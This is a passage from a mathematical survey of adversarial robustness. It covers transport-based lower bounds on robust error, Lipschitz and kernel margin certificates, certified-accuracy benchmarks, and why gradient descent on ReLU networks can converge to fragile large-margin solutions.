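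Multimarginal transport problems are computationally hard in general. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* leaves out groups above a chosen size to make the calculation manageable, then solves the smaller problem with linear programming or the Sinkhorn algorithm, an approximate method. Leaving out groups only restricts the adversary, so the result is still a lower bound. If all three points in the example could meet, counting only pairs would give a lower bound of 1/2 instead of 2/3. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, larger groups often contributed little.

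### Estimating the lowest error from a sample

In practice, we have to estimate the lowest robust error from data. This is difficult with a fixed radius because a tiny change in the data can change that error a lot, as in the earlier three-class example.

Kim and Kwon therefore use a smooth cost, such as $(\|x-x'\|/r)^q$ with $q>1$, and subtract it from the error the adversary causes. Suppose that two equally likely points of opposite classes are $2s$ apart. With a fixed radius, the lowest robust error is 1/2 if $s\le r$ and 0 otherwise. With the smooth cost, moving both points to the midpoint causes an error of 1/2 at a total cost of $(s/r)^q$. The adversary's best net result is

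$$\max\big\{0,\ \tfrac12-(s/r)^q\big\},$$

which changes continuously with $s$. The steepest slope is roughly $q/(2r)$ for large $q$, so the value becomes more sensitive to small changes in the data as the cost approaches the fixed-radius one.

In September 2026, Kim and Kwon proved two central limit theorems for smooth costs. The first covers the lowest adversarial risk, meaning error minus transport cost, calculated from $n$ independent samples. Its deviations from its own mean, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, approach a normal distribution. The limiting variance is the variance of $g(x,y)$, a function from the dual transport problem that gives each labelled input's contribution to the optimal value. The theorem requires $g$ to be unique. For two classes, Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness when each class has a density with connected support and the best attack leaves some data unpaired. If the attack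 pairs all the data, adding a constant to $g$ on one class and subtracting it on the other gives another solution, usually with a different variance.

The first theorem describes random variation around the average estimate, which may differ from the true risk. To remove this bias, the second theorem uses inputs with added random noise from a known distribution. It compares the sample risk with the true risk of the noisy distribution, so it does not give the risk of the original data.

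Kim and Kwon also bound how much worse a classifier fitted to the sample can be than the best classifier for the true distribution. In $d\ge3$ dimensions the bound falls as $n^{-1/d}$, while the random variation in the central limit theorems falls as $n^{-1/2}$. With 100 dimensions and a million samples, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.87 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.001. A narrow confidence interval for the estimated risk therefore does not guarantee that the fitted classifier is close to the best one.

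For normal classes with unknown means, Bhagoji and colleagues assume a normal prior distribution for the mean and calculate the lowest expected robust error that any learning rule can achieve after $n$ examples. Their exact formula removes the gap between earlier bounds by Schmidt and colleagues for l-infinity attacks, which placed the necessary number of examples between the orders of $r^2d/\log d$ and $r^2d$ in a low-noise setting.

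## Kernel machines and networks with a bounded rate of change

For a linear classifier, dividing the score margin by the dual norm of the weights gives the input margin. Kernel machines and neural networks have no such formula, and finding the nearest error can take a long search. But if the score cannot change faster than a known rate, a high score margin still guarantees that the input is at least a certain distance from the boundary.

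### From score margin to distance

Suppose that the score $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ in the norm that measures the perturbations, so that $|f(x')-f(x)|\le K\|x'-x\|$ for all inputs. If the classifier gets $x$ right and $x'$ wrong, the score margin falls from $y f(x)$ to zero or below between them. Therefore

$$\|x'-x\|\ \ge\ \frac{y f(x)}{K}.$$

The input margin is at least the score margin divided by the Lipschitz constant $K$. For a linear classifier, $K$ is the dual norm $\|w\|_*$ of the weight vector, and the bound is an equality.

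For other classifiers the bound can be far below the true distance, because $K$ is the steepest slope anywhere. For example, the score $f(x)=\min(x,1)$ on the real line has $K=1$. A positive input at 5 has score 1, so the bound guarantees a distance of 1, but the boundary is at 0, a distance of 5. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers designed to avoid this gap. Their score has a gradient of length exactly 1, so near the boundary the size of the score equals the distance to the boundary, and its sign gives the class.

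With several classes, the score is the difference between two outputs. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the corresponding bound for l2 perturbations. Let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the whole output vector $F$. The difference $F_y-F_j$ is the product of $F$ with a vector that has one entry of $1$ and one of $-1$. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so the difference changes by at most $\sqrt2K$ per unit of distance, and

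$$\text{input margin}\ \ge\ \frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,K}.$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ becomes 2 if the l-infinity norm measures both inputs and outputs, and 1 if the l1 norm does. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that treats the last layer separately. If $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the last layer's weights for two classes and $K'$ is the Lipschitz constant of everything before it, the difference between their scores changes by at most $K'\|w_y-w_j\|_2$ per unit of distance, which is smaller for classes with similar weights.

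### Margins in feature space

A kernel machine is a linear classifier in a transformed space. A feature map $\Phi$ turns each input into a vector, which may have infinitely many coordinates, and the score is $w\cdot\Phi(x)+b$. Training needs only the inner products of these vectors, $k(x,x')=\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x')$, which the kernel $k$ gives directly. A kernel support vector machine on separable data maximises the feature-space margin $g$, the smallest distance from any $\Phi(x_i)$ to the separating hyperplane.

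The Gaussian kernel of width $s$ is $k(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|_2^2/2s^2}$. If an adversary moves an input by an l2 distance $d$, the feature vector moves by

$$\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|=\sqrt{2-2e^{-d^2/2s^2}}\ \le\ \frac ds,$$

because $1-e^{-u}$ is never more than $u$. To reach the hyperplane the feature vector has to move at least $g$, so the input has to move at least $s\,g$.

The guaranteed distance is at most $0.707s$, however far apart the classes are. This is because the feature vectors of any two inputs are at most $\sqrt2$ apart, so $g$ is at most 0.707 when both classes are present.

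The feature-space margin can also rank classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose $s=1$, the positive points are at $-10$ and $10$, and the negative point is at $0$. The table compares the support vector machine with a machine that has no intercept and gives all three points equal weight.

| Score | Feature-space margin | Guaranteed distance | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12k(x,10)+\tfrac12k(x,-10)-k(x,0)+\tfrac14$ | 0.612 | 0.61 | 1.67 |
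| $k(x,10)+k(x,-10)-k(x,0)$ | 0.577 | 0.58 | 5 |

The support vector machine has the largest possible feature-space margin but only a third of the other machine's input margin. Inputs more than a few kernel widths apart all have feature vectors about $\sqrt2$ apart, so the feature-space margin hardly depends on the distance between those inputs.

Xu and colleagues extended their shared-budget theorem to kernels, where the budget $c$ limits the total movement of the feature vectors. With a Gaussian kernel, the feature vectors of distinct points are always separable, so the hinge loss plus $c\|w\|$ is only an upper bound on the worst case. This bound still covers movement of the inputs, because a total input movement of up to $s\,c$ moves the feature vectors by at most $c$.

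The converse fails, because most points of feature space do not correspond to any input. Xu and colleagues claim in an appendix theorem that, for kernels that decrease with distance, input and feature perturbations of matching size have equal effects on the score. A counterexample is $w=\Phi(x)$ with a Gaussian kernel. The score $w\cdot\Phi(x)$ is then 1, and changing the input cannot raise it, but changing the feature vector can. Only the half of the theorem that bounds the effect of input perturbations by that of feature perturbations holds.

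A feature-space margin does not guarantee an input margin if small input changes can move the feature vector a long way. Xu and colleagues give the example of a kernel that equals 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. Two training points of opposite classes then have a feature-space margin of 0.707, but the score at every new input is the intercept $b$, so the classifier gives all new inputs the same label and the input margin is zero.

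### Multiplying the layers

The usual way to bound $K$ for a network is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of its layers. In l2, the constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix is the matrix's largest singular value, and the constant of the ReLU activation, $\max\{0,z\}$, is 1.

The product of the layers' norms can be much larger than the network's actual rate of change. Take a network whose two layers multiply by the diagonal matrices $\mathrm{diag}(3,\,0.1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,3)$. Each has norm 3, so the product of the norms is 9. But each coordinate is stretched by one layer and shrunk by the other, so the network multiplies every vector by 0.3. The guaranteed distance is therefore 30 times too small, and with two such pairs of layers it would be 900 times too small.

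For a small convolutional network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a bound on the Lipschitz constant that was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant. Using the slope near each input instead of the steepest slope anywhere would have increased the guaranteed distance by a factor of only 1.13, and the smallest adversarial perturbation they found was 1.82 times that increased distance. Most of the looseness therefore came from multiplying the layers' bounds together.

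They then included the bound in training by adding $\sqrt2\,K r$, where $r$ is the desired radius, to the output of every wrong class before computing the loss. An input then counts as correct only if the classifier is guaranteed to classify it correctly under every perturbation within radius $r$. This gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss for a network, while the analogous step for a two-class linear classifier gives the exact worst-case loss. As with any fixed radius, training this way does not necessarily maximise the smallest margin.

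### The same bound over a Wasserstein ball

The Lipschitz constant also limits an adversary with a transport budget. Suppose that the loss rises by at most one unit per unit of lost score margin, as the hinge and logistic losses do. Moving probability a distance $t$ then raises its loss by at most $Kt$, so over a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$

$$\text{worst-case expected loss}\ \le\ \text{average loss}+\rho K .$$

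This bound equals the exact norm penalty for linear classifiers whose inputs can move anywhere, but it may not be exact for other classifiers. For example, suppose the score is $x$ limited to the range from $-1$ to $1$, with a positive point at 3 and a negative point at $-3$. The bound on the hinge loss is $\rho$, but the worst case is only $\rho/2$ for $\rho$ up to 4, because the adversary's most efficient attack moves probability from 3 to $-1$, which raises the loss from 0 to 2 at a perturbation cost of 4. For neural networks, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues only approximate the worst case, by adding a convex penalty to the ordinary loss.

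Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi proposed a tighter calculation for smooth losses in 2018. They fix the adversary's price $\lambda$ instead of its budget, charge for the squared distance, and minimise the average over the training data of

$$\phi_\lambda(x,y)=\max_{x'}\big[\ell(x',y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2\big],$$

where $\ell(x',y)$ is the network's loss at $x'$. In general this maximisation is hard, because gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum. Suppose, however, that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most $\beta$, and the penalty curves downwards at a rate of $2\lambda$. If $\lambda>\beta/2$, the difference is strictly concave, so it has a single maximum that gradient ascent can find.

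The duality argument for Wasserstein balls turns this into a certificate. If a distribution $Q$ is within a root-mean-square transport distance $\rho$ of the data, then

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \lambda\rho^2+\text{average of }\phi_\lambda .$$

The bound is exact when $\rho$ equals the root-mean-square distance that the maximising perturbations move the points. For example, suppose the loss is logistic, the score is $2x$, and the data are a positive point at 0.5 and a negative point at $-0.5$. Here $\beta=1$, so $\lambda=1$ is large enough. The best attack for this $\lambda$ moves both points to the boundary, a distance of 0.5, and the average of $\phi_\lambda$ is 0.443. At $\rho=0.5$ the bound is 0.693, which is exact. At $\rho=0.3$ it is 0.533, slightly above the true worst case of 0.513.

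Tsuzuku and colleagues object that the smoothness constant $\beta$ is usually unavailable or infinite. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps where a unit switches on, so $\beta$ is infinite and no perturbation penalty is large enough for the certificate to apply. Smooth activations remove the jumps, but multiplying bounds across layers can greatly overestimate $\beta$. The certificate also bounds only the average loss, so it gives no safe radius for an individual input.

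### Networks with Lipschitz constant 1

Dividing a network's outputs by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same decision boundary. Fixing the constant at 1 therefore adds no robustness by itself, but it makes the constant known before training and prevents training from lowering the loss by scaling up the scores. Training can then raise the score margin at a point only by moving the boundary away or by making the score rise more steeply between the boundary and the point, up to a slope of 1.

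Most designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. The product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product of their norms is exact. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to keep the weights orthogonal:

- A penalty on $\|W^\top W-I\|^2$ pushes each matrix towards orthogonality, but usually leaves it only approximately orthogonal.
- A formula can turn any matrix into an orthogonal one. For example, the matrix exponential of $\theta-\theta^\top$ is orthogonal for every square matrix $\theta$, so ordinary gradient descent can train $\theta$ freely.
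- The optimiser can start from orthogonal matrices and take only steps that keep them orthogonal.

ReLU activations make the bound loose again, because setting negative values to zero shrinks differences between inputs. Many of these networks instead sort their values in small groups, which preserves the length of the vector of values because only their order changes. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

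### A margin term and a transport term

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem connects these networks to optimal transport. It states that the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the largest difference in average score that a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can give them. Training a network to maximise this difference between the positive and negative classes separates their average scores, but the network can still classify poorly.

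Suppose the negative points are at 0, 1 and 3 and the positive points are at 2, 4 and 5. The largest difference between the two classes' average scores is $7/3$, and only a score that rises at rate 1 all the way from 0 to 5 attains it. The negative point at 3 then scores higher than the positive point at 2, so no threshold classifies all six points correctly.

In 2021, Serrurier and colleagues proposed the hinge-Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss, which adds a hinge term with margin $m$ and weight $\alpha$:

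$$\min_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\ \Big\{\mathbb E_-[f]-\mathbb E_+[f]+\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max\{0,\,m-y f(x)\}\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathbb E_+$ and $\mathbb E_-$ are averages over the two classes. In the example with $m=0.5$, the steadily rising score remains best for $\alpha<2$. For $\alpha>2$, the best score falls from 0.5 to $-0.5$ between 2 and 3 and classifies every point correctly. The difference in averages drops to $5/3$, but the hinge loss is zero.

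The transport term still matters after the hinge term has fixed the errors. At the point 0, the hinge loss is zero once the score reaches $-0.5$, which guarantees a distance of 0.5 to the boundary. With the transport term, the score there is $-1.5$, whose magnitude equals the true distance to the boundary at 1.5. In this example, the transport term improves the certificates of the more distant points but leaves the dataset's smallest input margin at 0.5.

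### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that are guaranteed to lie at least $r$ from the decision boundary. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of that size, so it can be well below the accuracy measured under known attacks.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest figures among Lipschitz networks. Its network updates orthogonal matrices directly and replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features, which preserve length exactly. The table compares it with BRONet (Lai and colleagues, 2025). All distances are l2, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

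| Dataset | Radius | BRONet | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 (clean accuracy) | 87.2% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 67.4% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 49.1% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 40.7% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | not reported | 22.4% |

CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000. For the CIFAR results, both networks were trained with extra images from a generative model, as was BRONet for its ImageNet result. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt has 512 million parameters and BRONet has 68 million, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new design. LipNeXt's advantage on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 5.5 percentage points on clean images to 1.3 at radius 108/255.

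These radii are small. A perturbation of l2 length 36/255 could change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels, or every value in a CIFAR image by about two thirds of a level. Networks trained to certify larger radii have lower clean accuracy. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii, and clean accuracy was 57.0% for the smaller radius and 41.0% for the larger.

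*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomised smoothing as the other leading method for l2 certificates. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If the two most likely classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ under the noise, the guaranteed radius is

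$$\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is now the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues derive the formula from the Lipschitz bound, because after the transformation $\Phi^{-1}$ each class probability changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, whatever the original classifier. On handwritten digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 92.0% at radius 1.25. However, estimating the probabilities takes thousands of runs of the network per image, and the certificate can be wrong with a small probability, which Hu and colleagues put at typically below 0.1%.

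Certificates from a Lipschitz constant are deterministic, but the software that computes them can still be wrong. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a common way to estimate a matrix's largest singular value, approaches that value from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and therefore too large a radius. Rounding can also cause errors, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to the certificates of a formally verified program, and showed that someone who controls a network's weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. His remedy keeps the exact-arithmetic Lipschitz constant and separately bounds how much rounding can change the outputs anywhere within the radius.

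## ReLU networks that maximise a margin in their weights

An ordinary ReLU network has no fixed limit on its rate of change, so once it classifies every training point correctly, training can keep lowering the logistic loss by scaling up the weights, as with linear classifiers. Gradient descent again favours weight directions with a large margin, but for a network this is the parameter margin, and a network with a larger parameter margin can have a much smaller input margin.

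Unless stated otherwise, the networks in this section have one hidden layer, perturbations are measured in the l2 norm, and training uses the exponential or logistic loss without an adversary.

### What gradient flow converges to

A network with $k$ hidden neurons has the score

$$f(\theta;x)=\sum_{j=1}^k v_j\max\{0,\,w_j\cdot x+b_j\},$$

where $\theta$ is the vector of all weights and biases. Multiplying $\theta$ by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every score by $\alpha^2$. A network is homogeneous of degree $L$ if its scores scale as $\alpha^L$, so this one has degree 2. Its parameter margin is the smallest value of $y_i f(\theta;x_i)/\|\theta\|_2^L$ on the training data. If we scale the weights so that the smallest score margin is 1, the largest parameter margin belongs to the smallest weights:

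$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad y_i f(\theta;x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

For a linear classifier through the origin, this is the hard-margin support vector machine.

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) builds on a theorem about gradient flow on homogeneous ReLU networks. If the flow ever reaches a small enough loss, with every training point classified correctly, then the loss goes to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to a KKT point of the problem above. Lyu and Li proved this in 2019 under the assumption that the direction converges, and Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that it does.

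A KKT point, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, satisfies the constraints and the first-order conditions for a minimum. Here these conditions are

$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,$$

with $\lambda_i=0$ for every point whose score margin is above 1. As with linear classifiers, only the points with the smallest score margins determine the limiting direction.

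For a linear classifier, the problem is convex, so every KKT point is the global solution. A network's constraints are not convex, so a KKT point might not maximise the parameter margin, just as a point with zero gradient might not be a minimum.

### A stationary point that is not a maximum

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro give an example with two inputs, $(1,\tfrac14)$ and $(-1,\tfrac14)$, both labelled $+1$, and a network with two hidden neurons and no biases. Suppose that initially one neuron is active at both inputs and has a positive output weight, while the other is active at neither. Standard random initialisation produces this case with a fixed positive probability. The inactive neuron has zero gradient, so it never changes, while the active one grows. The weights converge in direction to those of a network with $w_1=(0,2)$, $v_1=2$ and zero weights on the other neuron. This network has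 a score margin of 1 at both inputs, and its squared weight norm is 8.

With one neuron for each input, pointing towards that input and inactive at the other, a squared norm of 3.88 is enough, which raises the parameter margin from 0.125 to 0.26. The limit is not even a local maximum of this margin. If the active neuron is tilted slightly towards the first input and shortened so that the first score stays at 1 and the second falls to $1-2\delta$, the squared norm drops by about $8\delta$. The unused neuron can supply the missing $2\delta$ while adding only about $3.9\delta$ to the squared norm. The first-order conditions do not reflect this improvement because the unused neuron's output is a product of weights that are all zero, so a small change to only its input weights or only its output weight has no effect.

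The loss in parameter margin can be arbitrarily large. For inputs $(1,h)$ and $(-1,h)$, the limiting network has a squared norm of $2/h$, which grows without bound as $h$ approaches 0, while the better network's squared norm is at most 4.

In this example, at least, the network with the larger parameter margin also has the larger input margin. The limiting network has score zero wherever the second coordinate is negative, so its input margin is 0.25. The network with one neuron per input has its nearest error at the origin, and its input margin is 1.03.

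Diagonal linear networks, which can give gradient descent an l1 bias, can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the only training point is $(1,2)$, with label $+1$, and each weight in the network is a product of two parameters. If both parameters for the second coordinate start at zero, they stay there. The network then learns the direction $(1,0)$, which has an l-infinity margin of 1, although a margin of 2 is possible.

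Vardi, Shamir and Srebro also prove that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the global maximum, as do two-layer diagonal linear networks if no hidden neuron's weights vanish in the limit. A fully connected two-layer ReLU network reaches a local maximum if no hidden neuron receives an input of exactly zero at any training point, but that maximum may not be global.

### Orthogonal points

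Suppose the training points are $\sqrt d\,e_1,\dots,\sqrt d\,e_m$ in $d$ dimensions, where $e_i$ is the unit vector along coordinate $i$. Half of them have label $+1$ and half $-1$. The best linear classifier has to use all $m$ coordinates, and its input margin is $\sqrt{d/m}$. A nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, has input margin $\sqrt{d/2}$, half the distance between any two training points. No classifier that labels all the points correctly can have a larger margin. For $d=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, the two margins are 10 and 70.7.

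Both kinds of solution are possible for a network. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) compares two networks with one neuron per point. In the threshold network, a neuron is active only when its coordinate exceeds $\sqrt d/2$, which is 50 here, while in the network without thresholds it is active whenever its coordinate is positive. A third possibility, the averaging network, has one neuron per class, with weights that point towards the average of that class's points.

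Doubling a neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weight does not change the scores. The squared norm is smallest when the vector of input weights and bias has the same length as the output weight, and the table assumes this scaling when comparing parameter margins.

| Network | Squared norm at score margin 1 | Parameter margin | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, with thresholds | 200 | 0.005 | 50 |
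| One neuron per point, no thresholds | 2 | 0.5 | 14.0 |
| One neuron per class | 0.28 | 3.5 | 10 |

The network with the largest parameter margin has the smallest input margin. It has no thresholds, because they would add too much to the parameter norm. The inputs are long, so small weights are enough. A weight of 0.02 on a coordinate of 100 gives a neuron an input of 2, but a threshold needs a bias of $-1$. Without thresholds, any increase in another point's coordinate activates that point's neuron, and an adversary can activate many neurons together. To fool the network at a positive point, the adversary lowers that point's coordinate by 1.96 and raises each of the 50 coordinates of the negative class by 1.96. These changes are orthogonal, so the total distance is 14.0.

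Averaging increases the parameter margin for a similar geometric reason. The sum of 50 orthogonal vectors of equal length is about seven times as long as one vector, so one neuron for all 50 points needs far less total weight than 50 separate neurons. The tendency to merge the directions that distinguish a class is called feature averaging. The averaging network is no more robust than the best linear classifier.

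### Why every qualifying network is fragile

These comparisons don't show which network training finds. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir prove that on suitable data every KKT point is fragile, so it doesn't matter which one gradient flow reaches or how wide the network is. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- All $m$ training inputs have l2 length $\sqrt d$.
- Each class has at least a fixed share $c$ of the points.
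- If $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, then $m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$.

Then some multiple $z$ of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, of length at most $\frac{18\sqrt2}{c}\sqrt{d/m}$, can change the network's classification of every training point. Subtracting $z$ from any positive point lowers its score to $-1$ or less, and adding $z$ to any negative point raises its score to 1 or more. The direction of $z$ depends only on the data, so the same direction also works against every other network that satisfies the conditions.

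A robust network exists on the same data. If all inner products are at most $\beta d$ for some constant $\beta<1$, a threshold network with one neuron per point withstands any perturbation of length up to $(1-\beta)\sqrt d/4$. As $m$ grows, the gap in robustness between the two networks widens by a factor of order $\sqrt m$.

The proof starts from the KKT conditions for a single neuron:

$$w_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_i y_i s_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad b_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_i y_i s_{ij},$$

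where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is active at $x_i$, 0 if it is inactive, and something in between at the kink. Every neuron is therefore a combination of training points, with signs that depend on the labels.

The first step is to show that every training point has score margin exactly 1. A point with a higher score margin would have $\lambda_i=0$, so its score could come only from its small overlaps with the other points. Some other point would then need a large coefficient. But a point with a coefficient that large would itself have a score margin above 1, so its coefficient would have to be zero, which is a contradiction.

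Next, let $g=\sum_i y_i x_i$. For a neuron with a positive output weight,

$$w_j\cdot g\ \ge\ v_j\sum_i\lambda_i s_{ij}\,(d-mp)\ \ge\ 0,$$

because each point contributes its own squared length $d$ and the overlaps can cancel at most $mp$ of it. For neurons with a negative output weight, the inequality is reversed. If the adversary moves a positive point against $g$, it lowers the input to every positive neuron and raises the input to every negative neuron.

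Some negative neurons may be inactive at the starting point, so raising their inputs has no effect at first. The KKT conditions limit how far below zero these inputs can be, so a short initial move brings them all to at least zero. Every further step along $-g$ lowers the score.

The last step bounds how quickly the score falls. Each negative training point has score $-1$, so the negative neurons must carry enough weight. A point's own coefficient is multiplied by $d+1$ in its score, so roughly speaking each of the $cm$ or more negative points needs a coefficient of about $1/d$. Moving by $-\eta g$ therefore lowers the score by about $\eta\,cm$. The score reaches zero at $\eta\approx1/(cm)$, and since $g$ has length about $\sqrt{md}$, the distance is about $\frac1c\sqrt{d/m}$.

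The general constant in the theorem is loose. For the 100 orthogonal points it gives a length of 509, which is useless because the points are only 141 apart. Applying the individual steps of the proof to the same data gives an upper bound of 20.2 on the input margin of a network of any width that satisfies the KKT conditions. This bound is about twice the margin of the best linear classifier, while the threshold network has a margin of 50.

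For inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir bound the inner products by $\sqrt d\log d$, which limits the theorem to $m \le 24$ points when $d$ is one million. They extend it to datasets of any size if the points with score margin exactly 1 satisfy the same conditions, but one usually can't check this before training.

Their experiments suggest that the effect is more general. They trained networks of width 1,000 on random inputs with random labels, in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, with up to $d^{1.5}$ points (about 31,600 at the largest size). At least 92% of the training points had a score margin within 10% of the smallest. Perturbations along a single direction, the signed sum of these points, changed all their labels at a length well below $\sqrt d$. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. The experiments used only synthetic data and training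 points, so they don't measure how robust such networks are on natural images.

### Clusters and the networks that escape

The dataset can be larger if its points form clusters. In the simplest case, each of the 100 orthogonal points occurs a thousand times. The repeats add no new constraints, so the KKT points stay the same, and the number of clusters matters rather than the number of examples. Such a network can also do very well on new inputs. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate moves an input by about 50 but changes the averaging network's score by only about 0.04, because the noise is spread over 10,000 directions. A worst-case perturbation of length 10 changes the score by 1.

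*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites two 2023 proofs, one by Frei and colleagues and one by Melamed and colleagues, that gradient flow can lead to KKT points with a smaller input margin than necessary. It also cites Min and Vidal (2025), who showed that gradient flow on clustered data finds a network with certified robustness to perturbations of constant size when the network uses a polynomial ReLU, which raises a neuron's positive input to a power. The cluster centres in that result are orthonormal, so a constant size is comparable to the distance between clusters.

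For the orthogonal points, raising the ReLU to a power can make the network more robust. Suppose an adversary raises 50 coordinates to a tenth of their normal size. With an ordinary ReLU and one neuron per point, the combined effect is $50\cdot0.1=5$ times the score of a training point. With a cubed ReLU, it is only $50\cdot0.001=0.05$ times that score. Spreading the attack over many coordinates therefore no longer helps the adversary, and the network without thresholds has an input margin of 70.7, as large as the nearest-neighbour rule's.

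Training must also select this network over the averaging one. Suppose that each neuron computes $\max\{0,w\cdot x\}^q/\|w\|_2^{q-1}$ before its output is multiplied by the output weight, so that the network still has degree 2. Merging the 50 neurons of each class divides the squared norm by 7 at $q=1$ but multiplies it by 7 at $q=3$. The increase at $q=3$ depends on the division by $\|w\|_2^{q-1}$, without which merging would reduce the squared norm by a factor of 2.7.

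Smorodinsky and colleagues analyse an ordinary ReLU network that has no conflict between the margins. It has two neurons with fixed output weights, and its training points are $-1$ and $1$ on a line, with labels $-1$ and $+1$. Once the loss is low enough for both points to be right, gradient flow converges to the direction of

$$\tfrac12\max\{0,\,x+1\}-\tfrac12\max\{0,\,1-x\}.$$

Its boundary is at 0, so the input margin is 1, the largest possible.

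In these results, whether the network is robust depends on whether many weak responses can add up to a wrong answer. In the theorem for nearly orthogonal data, each class has many directions and the activation is linear above zero, so small changes in all the directions add up. Min and Vidal keep the many directions but use an activation that suppresses weak responses. Smorodinsky and colleagues keep the ReLU but have only one point per class. For two orthogonal points, the linear classifier and the nearest-neighbour rule also have the same margin, $\sqrt{d/2}$.

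### How slowly the boundary moves

Even where the limit is robust, gradient descent can approach it very slowly. For the two points on a line, Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that, from almost every starting point, the input margin after $t$ steps is short of 1 by an amount of order $1/\ln t$. Such a lower bound on the shortfall was previously known only for linear models. The bound doesn't follow from the slow growth of the weights alone, because the biases could in principle move the boundary quickly to the right place.

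If $w_1,b_1$ and $w_2,b_2$ are the weights and biases of the two neurons, the boundary is at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the initial weights, and the denominator grows as $\ln t$. The usual initialisation sets all biases to zero, so the boundary starts at 0, the best position. Training first moves it away from 0, because the neuron with the smaller weight has the larger loss and its bias grows faster. The boundary then returns at the logarithmic rate.

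Of 10,000 simulated runs with step size 0.05, 2,368 reached a low loss, and in about a tenth of these the numerator's limit was at least 1. With a numerator of 1, the boundary is still about 0.08 from the centre after a million steps, and getting within 0.01 would take more than $10^{40}$ steps. It is debatable whether a shortfall of 8% matters in practice. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, since these can contain the same slow dynamics, but prove the rate only for this small network.

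### Training against an adversary

Now replace each score margin with its worst value within the perturbation radius $r$. For a network, the worst perturbation depends on the weights in a complicated way, but multiplying the weights by $\alpha$ still multiplies the worst score margin by $\alpha^L$. The corresponding maximum-margin problem is therefore

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|\le r}y_i f(\theta;x_i+\delta)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

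Every network that satisfies these constraints has an input margin above $r$. Among these networks, the objective favours small weights but does not measure how far the input margin exceeds $r$.

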